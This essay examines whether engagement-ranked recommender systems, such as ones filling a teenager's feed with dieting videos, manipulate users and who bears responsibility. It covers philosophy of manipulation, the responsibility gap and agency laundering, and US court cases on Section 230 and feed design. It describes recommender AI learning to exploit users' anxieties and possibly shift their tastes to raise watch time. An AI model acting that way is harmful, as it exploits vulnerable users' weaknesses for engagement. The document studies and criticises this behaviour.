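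Of his predictions, the one about extremism has the least support. YouTube was already using reinforcement learning, yet its recommendations were more moderate than what the most partisan viewers chose for themselves. An earlier version of the recommender may have behaved differently. YouTube said that its 2019 changes cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent, but nobody outside the company can rebuild the old system to check.

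Outsiders can't see what reward a current system maximises, how far ahead it counts that reward, or what it would have shown with a shorter horizon. They also rarely have records of the same teenager's feed and choices over several years. A company could fill most of these gaps with one experiment, in which it kept a random group of users for a year on a version of its recommender that counts only short-term reward. It could then show all users the same even mix of videos for a day and compare what the two groups choose, looking separately at users who had shown early signs of an eating disorder. If Kuaishou's figures are typical, the short-term group would watch only about 0.1 percent less during the year.

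## Manipulation and responsibility when nobody intended the harm

A recommender system can fill a girl's feed with dieting videos even if nobody at the company wanted that and the ranking software had no plan to change her tastes. Suppose a fourteen-year-old lingers on such videos because she is anxious about her body. She never searches for them, and she feels worse after watching. The model has learned that similar viewers watch them to the end, so it shows her more, though no engineer has thought about dieting. People often say that the algorithm manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about whether that can be literally true, and about who is responsible if it is.

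### Does a manipulator have to intend it?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. Manipulation differs from persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which leaves only one rational option. People usually know when someone is trying to persuade or coerce them.

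One of their examples is close to the dieting case. In 2017 an Australian newspaper exposed internal Facebook documents on detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. A company would be manipulating girls if it deliberately sold them diet pills at such moments and they couldn't tell why they were seeing the advertisement.

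The girl in our example probably knows that her feed is personalised, but not that pausing for a few seconds counts as a sign of interest. So the influence is at least partly covert, and it works through her anxiety. But the company didn't intend to exploit that anxiety, so by this definition nobody manipulated her unless the software itself can have intentions.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a victim could prevent it by seeing through it, and would be partly at fault if she didn't. Governments might then educate the public and leave the manipulators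 alone. Susser and colleagues think that once we know about an influence, we can take it into account like any other. That seems optimistic for a girl with an eating disorder, who may know what the videos do to her and still be affected by them.

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. The company wants the girl to keep watching, and it ranks videos by predicted watch time whether or not they give her a reason to watch. The company therefore manipulates her even if nobody who works there has thought about dieting.

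On Klenk's account, a company that picks astronomy videos by predicted watch time manipulates astronomy fans too, because it is just as indifferent to their reasons. Klenk can accept this, because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents manipulate young children. But then knowing that a feed is manipulative doesn't help us much in judging whether it is harmful.

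### Can the algorithm be the manipulator?

Klenk's original definition of manipulation requires somebody to have an aim. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he replaces the aim with a function, which a system can have even if nobody intended its effects. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of holding attention, and it doesn't choose videos in order to show viewers reasons for watching them. Klenk now calls this lack of concern for reasons "indifference", because the earlier term, "carelessness", suggested that manipulators are lazy. He admits that it is still hard to keep the definition from covering too much.

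The philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson argue in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) that manipulation doesn't require intention. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that interest people. It learns to show everyone propaganda urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns, because viewers who fear an insurrection watch as closely as those who want one. The engineer never expected this and wasn't trying to manipulate anyone, and in their view the algorithm is the manipulator.

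An account of manipulation that doesn't require intention could easily count too many things as manipulation. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his rational decision-making but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition that the tendency to influence people in this way must partly explain why the behaviour occurs. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way, whereas the algorithm shows propaganda because of its effect on viewers.

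On this account, the algorithm manipulates the girl if anxiety keeps her and similar viewers watching longer than they would choose to, and the model ranks the videos highly for that reason. It doesn't manipulate her if they watch because they have decided to learn about nutrition, even though watch time looks the same in both cases.

| Account | Who manipulates the girl? | What would change the answer? |
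|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Nobody | Staff learn that anxiety keeps girls watching, and deliberately use it |
| Klenk, 2021 | The company | The company chooses videos for the reasons they give her |
| Klenk, 2024 | The recommender, because of its function | The recommender selects videos for the reasons they give her |
| Pepp and colleagues | The algorithm, if anxiety explains the viewing | Viewers would choose the videos on reflection |

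A fixed predictor that never plans ahead can be a manipulator on either of the last two accounts. It may therefore be true that the algorithm manipulated the girl, but this doesn't by itself support the agency explanation, which needs a system that pursues its goal by a method nobody specified. Pepp and colleagues conclude that companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms, so they don't use their account to excuse companies.

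### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, and ask how each could be measured. They don't settle on a definition.

As in the simulations described earlier, any model trained on watch time has an incentive to show the girl videos that hold her attention now. It has an incentive to change her tastes only if its training has a longer horizon or involves repeated selection among versions. Even then, it may never learn to act on that incentive.

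Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. They cite a definition inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A fixed predictor doesn't foresee changes in the girl's tastes, because it predicts only how she will react to the next video. A reinforcement learner might meet all four conditions, but many have no explicit model of the world that an auditor could inspect for foresight.

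A definition of manipulation that requires only incentive, covertness and harm, without intent, would count some accidents as manipulation. Suppose a bandit algorithm shows a girl one dieting video as an experiment, and the video hurts her. The algorithm's reward favours showing such videos, and she doesn't know why this one appeared, so the case meets all three conditions.

Covertness is difficult to measure because asking people whether they noticed an influence may prompt them to say yes. It's also unclear what people must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert. A viewer may know that software picks her videos without knowing what it measures, and even its engineers may not know what it has learned.

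Under the test for harm that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. This test works badly when applied to one recommendation at a time. Removing all forty dieting videos might make a great difference to the girl even if removing any one of them might make none, so the test has to be applied to the company's overall method of ranking videos.

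Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users what they want to want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. If the girl said she wished she thought less about dieting, that would be better evidence of what she wants than her watch time. But a company has a financial interest in ignoring some of these answers, and it shouldn't follow all of them, because a girl with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for help to eat less.

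On one view, attributing intent to a system does not excuse its designers, who remain responsible for its safety. Some philosophers have argued, however, that learning systems can leave nobody responsible for what they do.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of this argument comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We can justly hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
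2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. We therefore can't justly hold either of them responsible for what it does in such cases.

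Matthias adds that society can't realistically give up these machines, because simpler ones couldn't do the work.

Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of a tall office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that some errors are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error, even with proof that waiting times will eventually be as short as possible. Matthias's other examples of learning systems include one that used reinforcement learning to filter web documents for individual users, an early relative of today's recommenders.

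A social media company could make the same defence by saying that no engineer chose the girl's videos, that the model learned from millions of viewers, and that it has changed since.

But the argument covers only particular acts of the machine. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual didn't properly disclose their dangers. That concession covers much of what parents allege. They say the company gave children a product that was likely to do this to some of them and didn't warn anyone, without claiming that an engineer should have known which video their daughter would see on a given evening.

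### Negligence, employers and scapegoats

A company can foresee a risk without knowing whom it will affect. Suppose it has ten million teenage users, and its tests show that one feed in 1,000 fills with extreme dieting videos. It then knows that about 10,000 teenagers will get such feeds, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that the machine won't err, but negligence doesn't depend on that guarantee. Someone who speeds past a school is negligent without knowing which child might step into the road.

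A company can also be negligent about a risk it never looked for. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham consider both what a company knew and what it could reasonably have found out. Amnesty International's French test of TikTok found a pattern within 20 minutes, which suggests that a company could easily find such risks if it looked.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) offers a simpler reply to Matthias. In a well-known example, an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, and nobody seems to be to blame. The paper argues that the commander had control because he could have left the weapon switched off. This shows that he made a choice, but not how much blame he deserves. We would judge a commander who tested the weapon carefully differently from one who didn't test it, even though both chose to switch it on.

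Another reply is that the law can make an employer pay for harm even if the employer did nothing wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the losses. Chan and colleagues compare AI systems with employees to separate a machine's agency from a company's responsibility. But employers normally pay only when an employee has done something wrong, and a recommender can't be careless, so a law based on the analogy would have to define a faulty recommendation.

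Helen Nissenbaum, who helped develop the hidden-influence account of manipulation, argues that computers make it harder to hold people accountable. As Rubel and colleagues explain, she identifies four obstacles: many people contribute to a system, software has bugs, people can use the computer as a scapegoat, and companies can own software without being liable for it. All four apply to large recommenders. They make responsible people hard to identify or pursue, but they don't prove that nobody is responsible.

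*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the debate between "fatalists", who think the responsibility gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. For recommenders, the deflationists have the better case. A company can test its feed, watch what it does and change it within hours. It could also show teenagers posts in chronological order or stop recommending dieting videos altogether, neither of which requires learning from their behaviour. These alternatives weaken Matthias's claim that learning machines are indispensable. Perhaps nobody is to blame for a first injury that no reasonable test would have predicted, but that gap is much smaller than the one he described.

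### Dividing blame among data, algorithms and people

Hosanagar and Miller, in *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?*, attribute the results of a system like a news feed to its data, its algorithm and the people who use it. Their main example is a 2015 study by Facebook's own researchers of 10.1 million American users. It measured how much of the news at each stage came from the other political side:

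| News from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If users got news from random people on Facebook | 45% | 40% |
| Among stories that friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Among stories that the feed displayed | 22% | 34% |
| Among stories that users clicked | 21% | 30% |

For liberals, the choice of friends lowered the share by 21 percentage points, while the ranking lowered it by only 2. For conservatives, the choice of friends lowered it by 5 points, the ranking by 1 and clicks by 4. Hosanagar and Miller conclude that algorithms were not the main cause of the filter bubble, but add that this wouldn't absolve Facebook of all responsibility.

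These numbers are hard to interpret because people are more likely to click on stories near the top, so the ranking may have affected the last step too. The parts also interact. In a Chilean experiment that Hosanagar and Miller describe, an algorithm built to recommend politically diverse accounts showed people more of them, but users accepted fewer of its recommendations than those of an ordinary algorithm. In their own research on more than 1,700 iTunes users, recommendations made people's listening more alike. How much an algorithm contributes therefore depends on the service, and we can infer little about dieting videos from a small effect on political news.

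Even if we knew how much each factor contributed to a harm, we wouldn't know how to divide the blame. In the dieting case, the data are other viewers' habits, the algorithm turns predicted watch time into a score, and the human contribution is the girl's own lingering. But the company decided to treat lingering as interest, and it could make an exception for dieting. A shopkeeper who sells whisky to a fourteen-year-old can't shift part of the blame to her because she asked to buy it. Blame also isn't a fixed total, so the person who posted dangerous diet advice can be fully responsible for posting it, and the company fully responsible for recommending it to children.

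The three-part division is more useful for finding remedies. Milton and Chancellor (2022), in *The Users Aren't Alright*, found that Amazon's page for a caffeine supplement also recommended an appetite suppressant and a weight-loss supplement. These may be reasonable predictions of what people buy together, but they could encourage a customer with an eating disorder to abuse the products. Milton and Chancellor ask who is accountable for recommendations that "no one would intend to make". They also suggest filtering harmful behaviour out of the data, excluding some products from recommendations, and testing how recommendations affect vulnerable people. Amazon could do all of these, whoever or whatever contributed most to the problem.

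### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for a way of avoiding responsibility by letting a process appear to have made one's decision. They give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. The chair appoints a committee of people known to oppose the subject, and then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. A company launders its agency in the same way if:

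1. it is morally responsible for something, such as what it recommends to children;
2. it gives something else, such as a ranking system, a causal role in it;
3. it implies that the system has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. it thereby obscures how far it caused the result itself;
5. it therefore fails to account properly for what happened.

The last condition excludes cases of honest delegation. If the chair had appointed a committee because they were committed to democracy, even if they expected the same result, they would owe colleagues an explanation only for appointing it.

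In 2017 ProPublica journalists found that Facebook let advertisers target a category called "Jew hater", which contained more than 2,200 users, and that its software suggested other categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". Rubel and colleagues have no doubt that this was true, but it didn't explain why Facebook had let software create and sell audiences with so little human checking, which saved the company labour costs.

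A social media company would do much the same if it told the girl's parents that its algorithm simply shows people what interests them. That answer sounds neutral but leaves out the company's decision to measure interest by watch time. X's former head of product gave a better answer when he traced provocative posts to the formula's prediction of replies. Whether or not X's fix worked, he was explaining a decision the company had made.

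Merely blaming the computer is a denial of responsibility, and it becomes laundering only if the other conditions hold. Laundering also doesn't depend on how much harm the system does, since a company can obscure its part in a fairly harmless system or be open about its part in a dangerous one. Rubel and colleagues add that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be laundering. They imagine a manufacturer that sells a learning robot toy without fully testing whether it might knock over a toddler, then says nobody could have anticipated the injury because machine learning is opaque.

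The statement "the system learned to draw her into dieting videos" may be accurate, but a company is being evasive if it says this instead of explaining why it trained the system on watch time and released it to children.

### When a surprise becomes a choice

A company can truthfully say that it didn't intend an effect when it launched a system, but that stops being an excuse once it knows about the effect and keeps the system running. Suppose the dieting feeds surprise the designers in January and a researcher reports them in February. If the company is still running the same system in June, it has chosen to keep producing those feeds. It may still wish they didn't happen, but it has accepted them, just as a factory owner may regret that his waste poisons a river and accept the poisoning to stay in business.

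Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that wants girls to keep watching, and knows that anxiety keeps many of them there, fits that description well.

Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that angry reactions were associated with worse posts, so keeping the extra weight on those reactions after that was a choice. Similarly, Amnesty International published its first findings about TikTok in 2023, so the company had little reason to be surprised when the French accounts showed a similar pattern in 2025.

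Knowing that a system causes harm doesn't by itself make a company wrong to keep it. The company needs time to fix the problem, and the fix must not do more harm than the problem did. Chronological feeds, for example, raised the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook, so a company might have good reason to keep its ranking after finding a problem with it. It should then be able to explain what it compared and why it made that decision. It also matters who knew, because a junior researcher may be unable to change anything, while an executive who reads her report usually can.

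A company judged only by what it knew would have a reason not to investigate. It could avoid studying teenagers, for example, and never learn that its system was harming them. The test of what the company knew at the time therefore has to be combined with the negligence standard, which also covers what it could reasonably have found out before launch.

A company has a weaker excuse for being surprised by harm when its system is adaptive. Suppose engineers remove dieting videos and the recommender starts filling the same girls' feeds with cosmetic surgery videos. Nobody predicted that topic, but the company already knew from the dieting videos that its system tended to find material that exploits worries about appearance. Engineers who know that a system finds unexpected ways to earn its reward also know that they have to watch for them. Evidence for the agency explanation would therefore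 add to the company's duties.

### Do people blame a company less for a machine's decision?

Companies have a reason to blame the algorithm if doing so reduces the blame they receive. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, using eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. The studies involved more than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States, according to the blog post *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and they were less likely to find the company legally liable.

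Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived motive, arguing that people think a machine can't be prejudiced, so its discrimination seems less hateful. In one experiment with more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible. However, participants were angrier if male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm.

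Automating decisions also has a drawback for companies. Bigman and colleagues found that companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did.

Later work complicates the explanation. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who took the same discriminatory action. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict isn't simply a dispute between rival teams. The result was presented as a conference poster, and it concerns the motives people see in an algorithm more than the blame they put on its owner. Still, it suggests that people don't always regard software as innocent.

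All of these studies concern discrimination, where motive is central to the wrong. Parents who accuse a social media company of harming their daughter don't usually claim that anyone wanted to hurt her, so a machine's lack of malice may do less to reduce their anger. They are more likely to accuse the company of carelessness, and a company can be careless even when an algorithm makes the recommendations. Participants in an experiment also base their judgments on a short description, while jurors may hear weeks of evidence about who chose the metrics and what they knew.

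## How American courts attribute what an algorithm does

Before an American jury can hear evidence about who chose a company's metrics, a judge usually has to decide whether the law allows the claim. If the parents of the girl with the dieting videos sued, the result might depend on how the law describes what the company did when its software put a stranger's video in her feed. Judges and lawyers have described such recommendations in four ways.

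| A recommendation is | Does Section 230 block the claim? | Does the First Amendment protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's content | Yes | Courts rarely need to ask |
| The company's own speech | No | Yes, though not against every claim |
| Part of a product's design | Not if the company could fix the design without checking posts | Disputed |
| A machine's output that expresses no human choice | Unsettled | Perhaps not |

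Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and a court order to pay damages for speech can count as a restriction. That protection is strong but not complete, since a newspaper can still lose a defamation case.

Companies describe their algorithms in whatever way suits the case. After losing a trial in Los Angeles in 2026, Meta argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's content. In a dispute over a California law on feeds, it argued that its personalised feeds express Meta's own message.

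### Other people's content

In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, argued that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalise the killer. A federal appeals court relied on Section 230 to uphold the dismissal of her claims. It reasoned that arranging other people's posts is ordinary work for a publisher, whether an editor or an algorithm does it.

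In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Nelson and Berzon (2026) applied a similar rule to a case from Myanmar, although both judges think the rule is too broad. They sit on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Two women from the Rohingya minority had sued Meta for at least $150 billion, on behalf of themselves and others, over attacks on their villages. They alleged that Facebook's ranking favoured hateful posts because people reacted to them, and so encouraged people to write more of them.

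Nelson gives the example of a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story attracts more comments and shares, so the software shows it to more people, and the user learns which kind of post gets attention.

The women called this a defective product. Nelson answered that a court asks what the company would have had to do differently, whatever the claim is called. Section 230 blocks the claim if the company would have had to monitor other people's posts. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions also treat matching users with content as publishing, even when the users didn't ask for the content. Facebook also hadn't contributed to what made the posts unlawful, since the women hadn't plausibly alleged that its algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others.

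The algorithm's neutral treatment of content therefore helped Meta. Courts would probably also consider a feed neutral if it filled with dieting videos only because a girl lingered on them.

All three judges on the panel thought binding precedents had stretched the word "publisher" too far. Berzon, joined by the third judge, wrote that a service that studies people's habits to recommend content acts more like a matchmaker or a recruiter. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request, according to *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026). The law professor Eric Goldman defends the older reading in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* and thinks the facts "sound like a straightforward Section 230 situation".

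### The company's own speech

The judges' doubts come partly from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own standards to decide which posts a feed displays and in what order. The majority drew on an older case in which the court held that Florida couldn't force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to criticism.

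Less than two months later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia used this protection against a company. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok had recommended videos of a choking stunt to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court reasoned that if TikTok's selection of videos is its own expression, it isn't information that someone else provided, so Section 230 doesn't cover it. The court let her mother's claims go ahead but didn't find TikTok liable.

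*Patterson v. Meta* (2025) suggests that plaintiffs may gain little from arguing that recommendations are a platform's own speech. Survivors and relatives of victims of the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York, sued several platforms over recommendations that they said had radicalised the killer. A state appeals court ruled for the companies by three votes to two. The majority applied Section 230, then added that if the recommendations were the companies' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead. But classifying recommendations as speech doesn't settle how much protection they have against a particular claim.

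Judges Nelson and Berzon both think a company's recommendations can be its own message, but they disagree about which ones. Berzon thinks all of them are. Nelson is more confident about systems that tailor a feed to each person, and even more confident about a company that promotes posts because it agrees with them. He wanted a case with a more modern algorithm than Facebook's from 2009.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, lawyers had come to expect that a platform that adds something of its own to users' posts might lose some protection under Section 230 but should gain First Amendment protection for what it adds. A dispute in California has made that First Amendment protection less certain.

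### A machine's output

The majority in *Moody* expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, without regard to content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately about how automation might matter. If a company decides to remove certain messages and builds an algorithm to find them, the software carries out a human choice. It is less clear that anyone is expressing anything if an algorithm simply shows each user whatever they will probably like. She also considered owners who ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what counts as hateful. In that case, a human may not have made the kind of choice that the First Amendment protects.

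California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) has tested the first of these doubts. The act bars services from giving an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors unless a parent gives verified consent. The definition covers almost any feed that uses information about the person or their device to select or rank users' posts, with exceptions such as posts by creators the person has asked to see. Services must also let parents limit their children's time on these feeds, and the default limit is one hour a day.

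In an earlier round of litigation, the Ninth Circuit described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences. Meta, TikTok and Google then each tried to show that their feeds were expressive. Google, for example, claimed that YouTube's feed expressed the message that the user would find the videos interesting and enriching.

On 5 August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the rules on personalised feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He wrote that a decision to show people what will probably keep them engaged is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A company shows someone a series of cat videos because they will probably keep that person engaged, whether or not its directors have any opinion about cats. Content moderation is different because people write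 rules about what they find unacceptable and the software applies them. Davila noted that a company can write rules condemning content that encourages self-harm while its recommender promotes that content.

The companies replied that their employees had made many decisions, including the decision to maximise engagement. Davila was not persuaded that choosing this goal expresses anything, because the goal does not determine what the company will show.

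To claim free speech protection, the companies stressed the role of the people who built the algorithm, which reverses the usual argument about blame. A company facing an injury claim has a reason to stress instead that no person chose the videos. It can't easily argue both, because opposing lawyers can quote its engineers' sworn statements from one case in the other.

A company that loses the free-speech argument is also still responsible for its design. Davila was deciding whether California could enforce a statute, not whether anyone was liable for an injury. But under his reasoning, the companies still chose to rank by predicted interest, even if that choice expressed nothing. Negligence law covers many choices that aren't expressive, such as how steep to make a staircase.

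However, the same reasoning could help a company under Section 230. Davila agreed with California that personalised feeds are like "dumb pipes", and in the Myanmar case the Ninth Circuit protected Facebook partly because its algorithm was neutral. Davila's view also undercuts *Anderson*, where the claims survived because the feed was TikTok's own expression. A plaintiff who accepts his view needs another way to avoid Section 230, such as arguing, as Berzon does, that recommending isn't publishing, or bringing a claim about design.

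Some feeds do more than mirror their users, because the company chooses how much each reaction counts. Two companies with identical records about a girl could therefore show her different videos. Most large platforms also include quality scores in the ranking, which makes Davila's distinction between moderation at the start and personalisation afterwards less clear. Giving comments heavy weight doesn't turn a feed into speech, since a company may do it only to bring people back. Quality scores look more like editorial judgement, and Davila acknowledged that further evidence could show that the rules are unconstitutional.

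The First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the order a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Davila answered that minors can still search for whatever they like, though searching helps less if they don't know what exists. EPIC (2026), whose brief Davila cited several times, defends his distinction, arguing that removing hate speech is clearly expressive, while showing people whatever will make them use a service more is not. The companies have appealed, and Davila refused to block the rules in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

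### A product's design and the Los Angeles trial

Plaintiffs can try to avoid both defences by suing over how a company built its app. The model for such suits is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents sued after a fatal high-speed crash. They argued that a Snapchat filter displaying the user's speed had encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because the alleged danger came from the filter, not from anything another user had posted.

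Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian whom court papers call K.G.M., brought the first test case over compulsive use of social media to reach a jury in Los Angeles. She sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, but Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11.

The plaintiff's lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). They also used internal documents to argue that the companies deliberately made the apps addictive and knew that the apps were harming young people. All four features are separate from the ranking, although autoplay and infinite scroll deliver the videos and posts it selects.

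Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, while constantly comparing herself with others. The companies answered that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. They pointed to medical records indicating emotional and physical abuse at home, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

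According to Michigan Public, the jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. They didn't have to decide whether the companies had created her problems.

On 25 March 2026, after five weeks of evidence and 43 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million to compensate Kaley and another $3 million to punish the companies. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) reports that the jury split the award 70–30, or $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. Kaley's lead lawyer, who had shown the jurors a jar of sweets, each standing for a billion dollars of the companies' worth, admitted afterwards that he had expected more.

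The companies asked for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's argument that Kaley was addicted to other people's content. If accepted, that argument would have given Meta a complete defence. The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Google has also told an appeals court that YouTube is a video sharing and streaming service, not social media.

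### New Mexico's case

New Mexico's case against Meta depended less on how a court describes a recommendation, because a company is responsible for its own misleading claims about safety, whoever wrote the posts on its platform. The state had accused Meta of failing to protect children from predators on Facebook and Instagram. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta had broken state consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms, and ordered it to pay $375 million.

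In the second phase, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. On 7 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health, with $420 million for treatment and $147 million for awareness and prevention over five years. The jury's award brought the total to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal.

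### What the Ninth Circuit left undecided

About 2,400 related lawsuits are before federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, and roughly 3,300 more are in California's state courts. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 blocks some claims about the design of particular features but not others. Meta and TikTok appealed the ruling without waiting for a trial.

On 10 August 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel dismissed these appeals as premature (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). The judges held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. The law allows an immediate appeal over immunity from suit because a defendant wrongly put on trial has lost that protection for good, whereas a defence to liability can still succeed on appeal after the trial. The judges therefore had no jurisdiction to review the rulings yet, and they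 did not decide whether Section 230 covers design. They also dismissed the plaintiffs' appeals, which left Gonzalez Rogers's limits on the claims in place.

EFF, a digital rights group, calls the result absurd and says it contradicts the text and aims of Section 230. Delay reduces the value of the defence, especially for a small service that can't afford a trial and has to settle. Meta has also settled some cases, although it can afford many trials.

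Gonzalez Rogers's first trial, in a case several states brought, ended within days when Meta settled. In Los Angeles, jury selection for a case against Meta and Snap began in late October. The plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., had started using social media at 13 and 15. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports that Meta settled with S.J. first and with K.D.B. on 30 October. Snap settled with both on 2 November, two days before opening statements were due. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, so no jury decided the case.

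Another Los Angeles case, due for trial in August, also ended without a verdict. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and the plaintiff then dropped the remaining claims against Meta (Kitson, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). Settlements limit a company's costs, spare its executives from testifying and keep internal documents out of public view, so they are poor evidence of what a jury would have found.

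Some plaintiffs have lost before trial. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### Can courts separate design from content?

Critics of the design theory, including Techdirt, argue that it depends on content even though it appears not to. They reason that nobody would scroll all night through bus timetables, so infinite scroll can harm people only because of what it delivers. If juries punish companies for infinite scroll, the companies might protect themselves by removing lawful posts that could upset some young user, which Section 230 is meant to prevent.

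The critics are right that content matters. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that autoplay's effects depend on what plays next. Nelson wrote that calling Facebook a product only hides the fact that the harm in Myanmar came from what people posted.

Colorado's solicitor general, Shannon Stevenson, gave a good reply at the Ninth Circuit hearing in January when she said the states' complaints concerned features that companies "can remedy without looking at any third party content at all", according to The Next Web. A company can stop sending notifications at night without knowing what any video shows. The Netflix experiment found that autoplay can lengthen viewing even when the recommendations stay the same. Harms also commonly have two causes. A crash may require both a wet road and bad brakes, and the manufacturer can still be liable for the brakes.

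Under Stevenson's test, the girl's parents could sue over notifications that woke her, and probably over a feed that never ends. They would have more trouble arguing that the company should have shown her fewer dieting videos, because its software would have to recognise which videos are about dieting.

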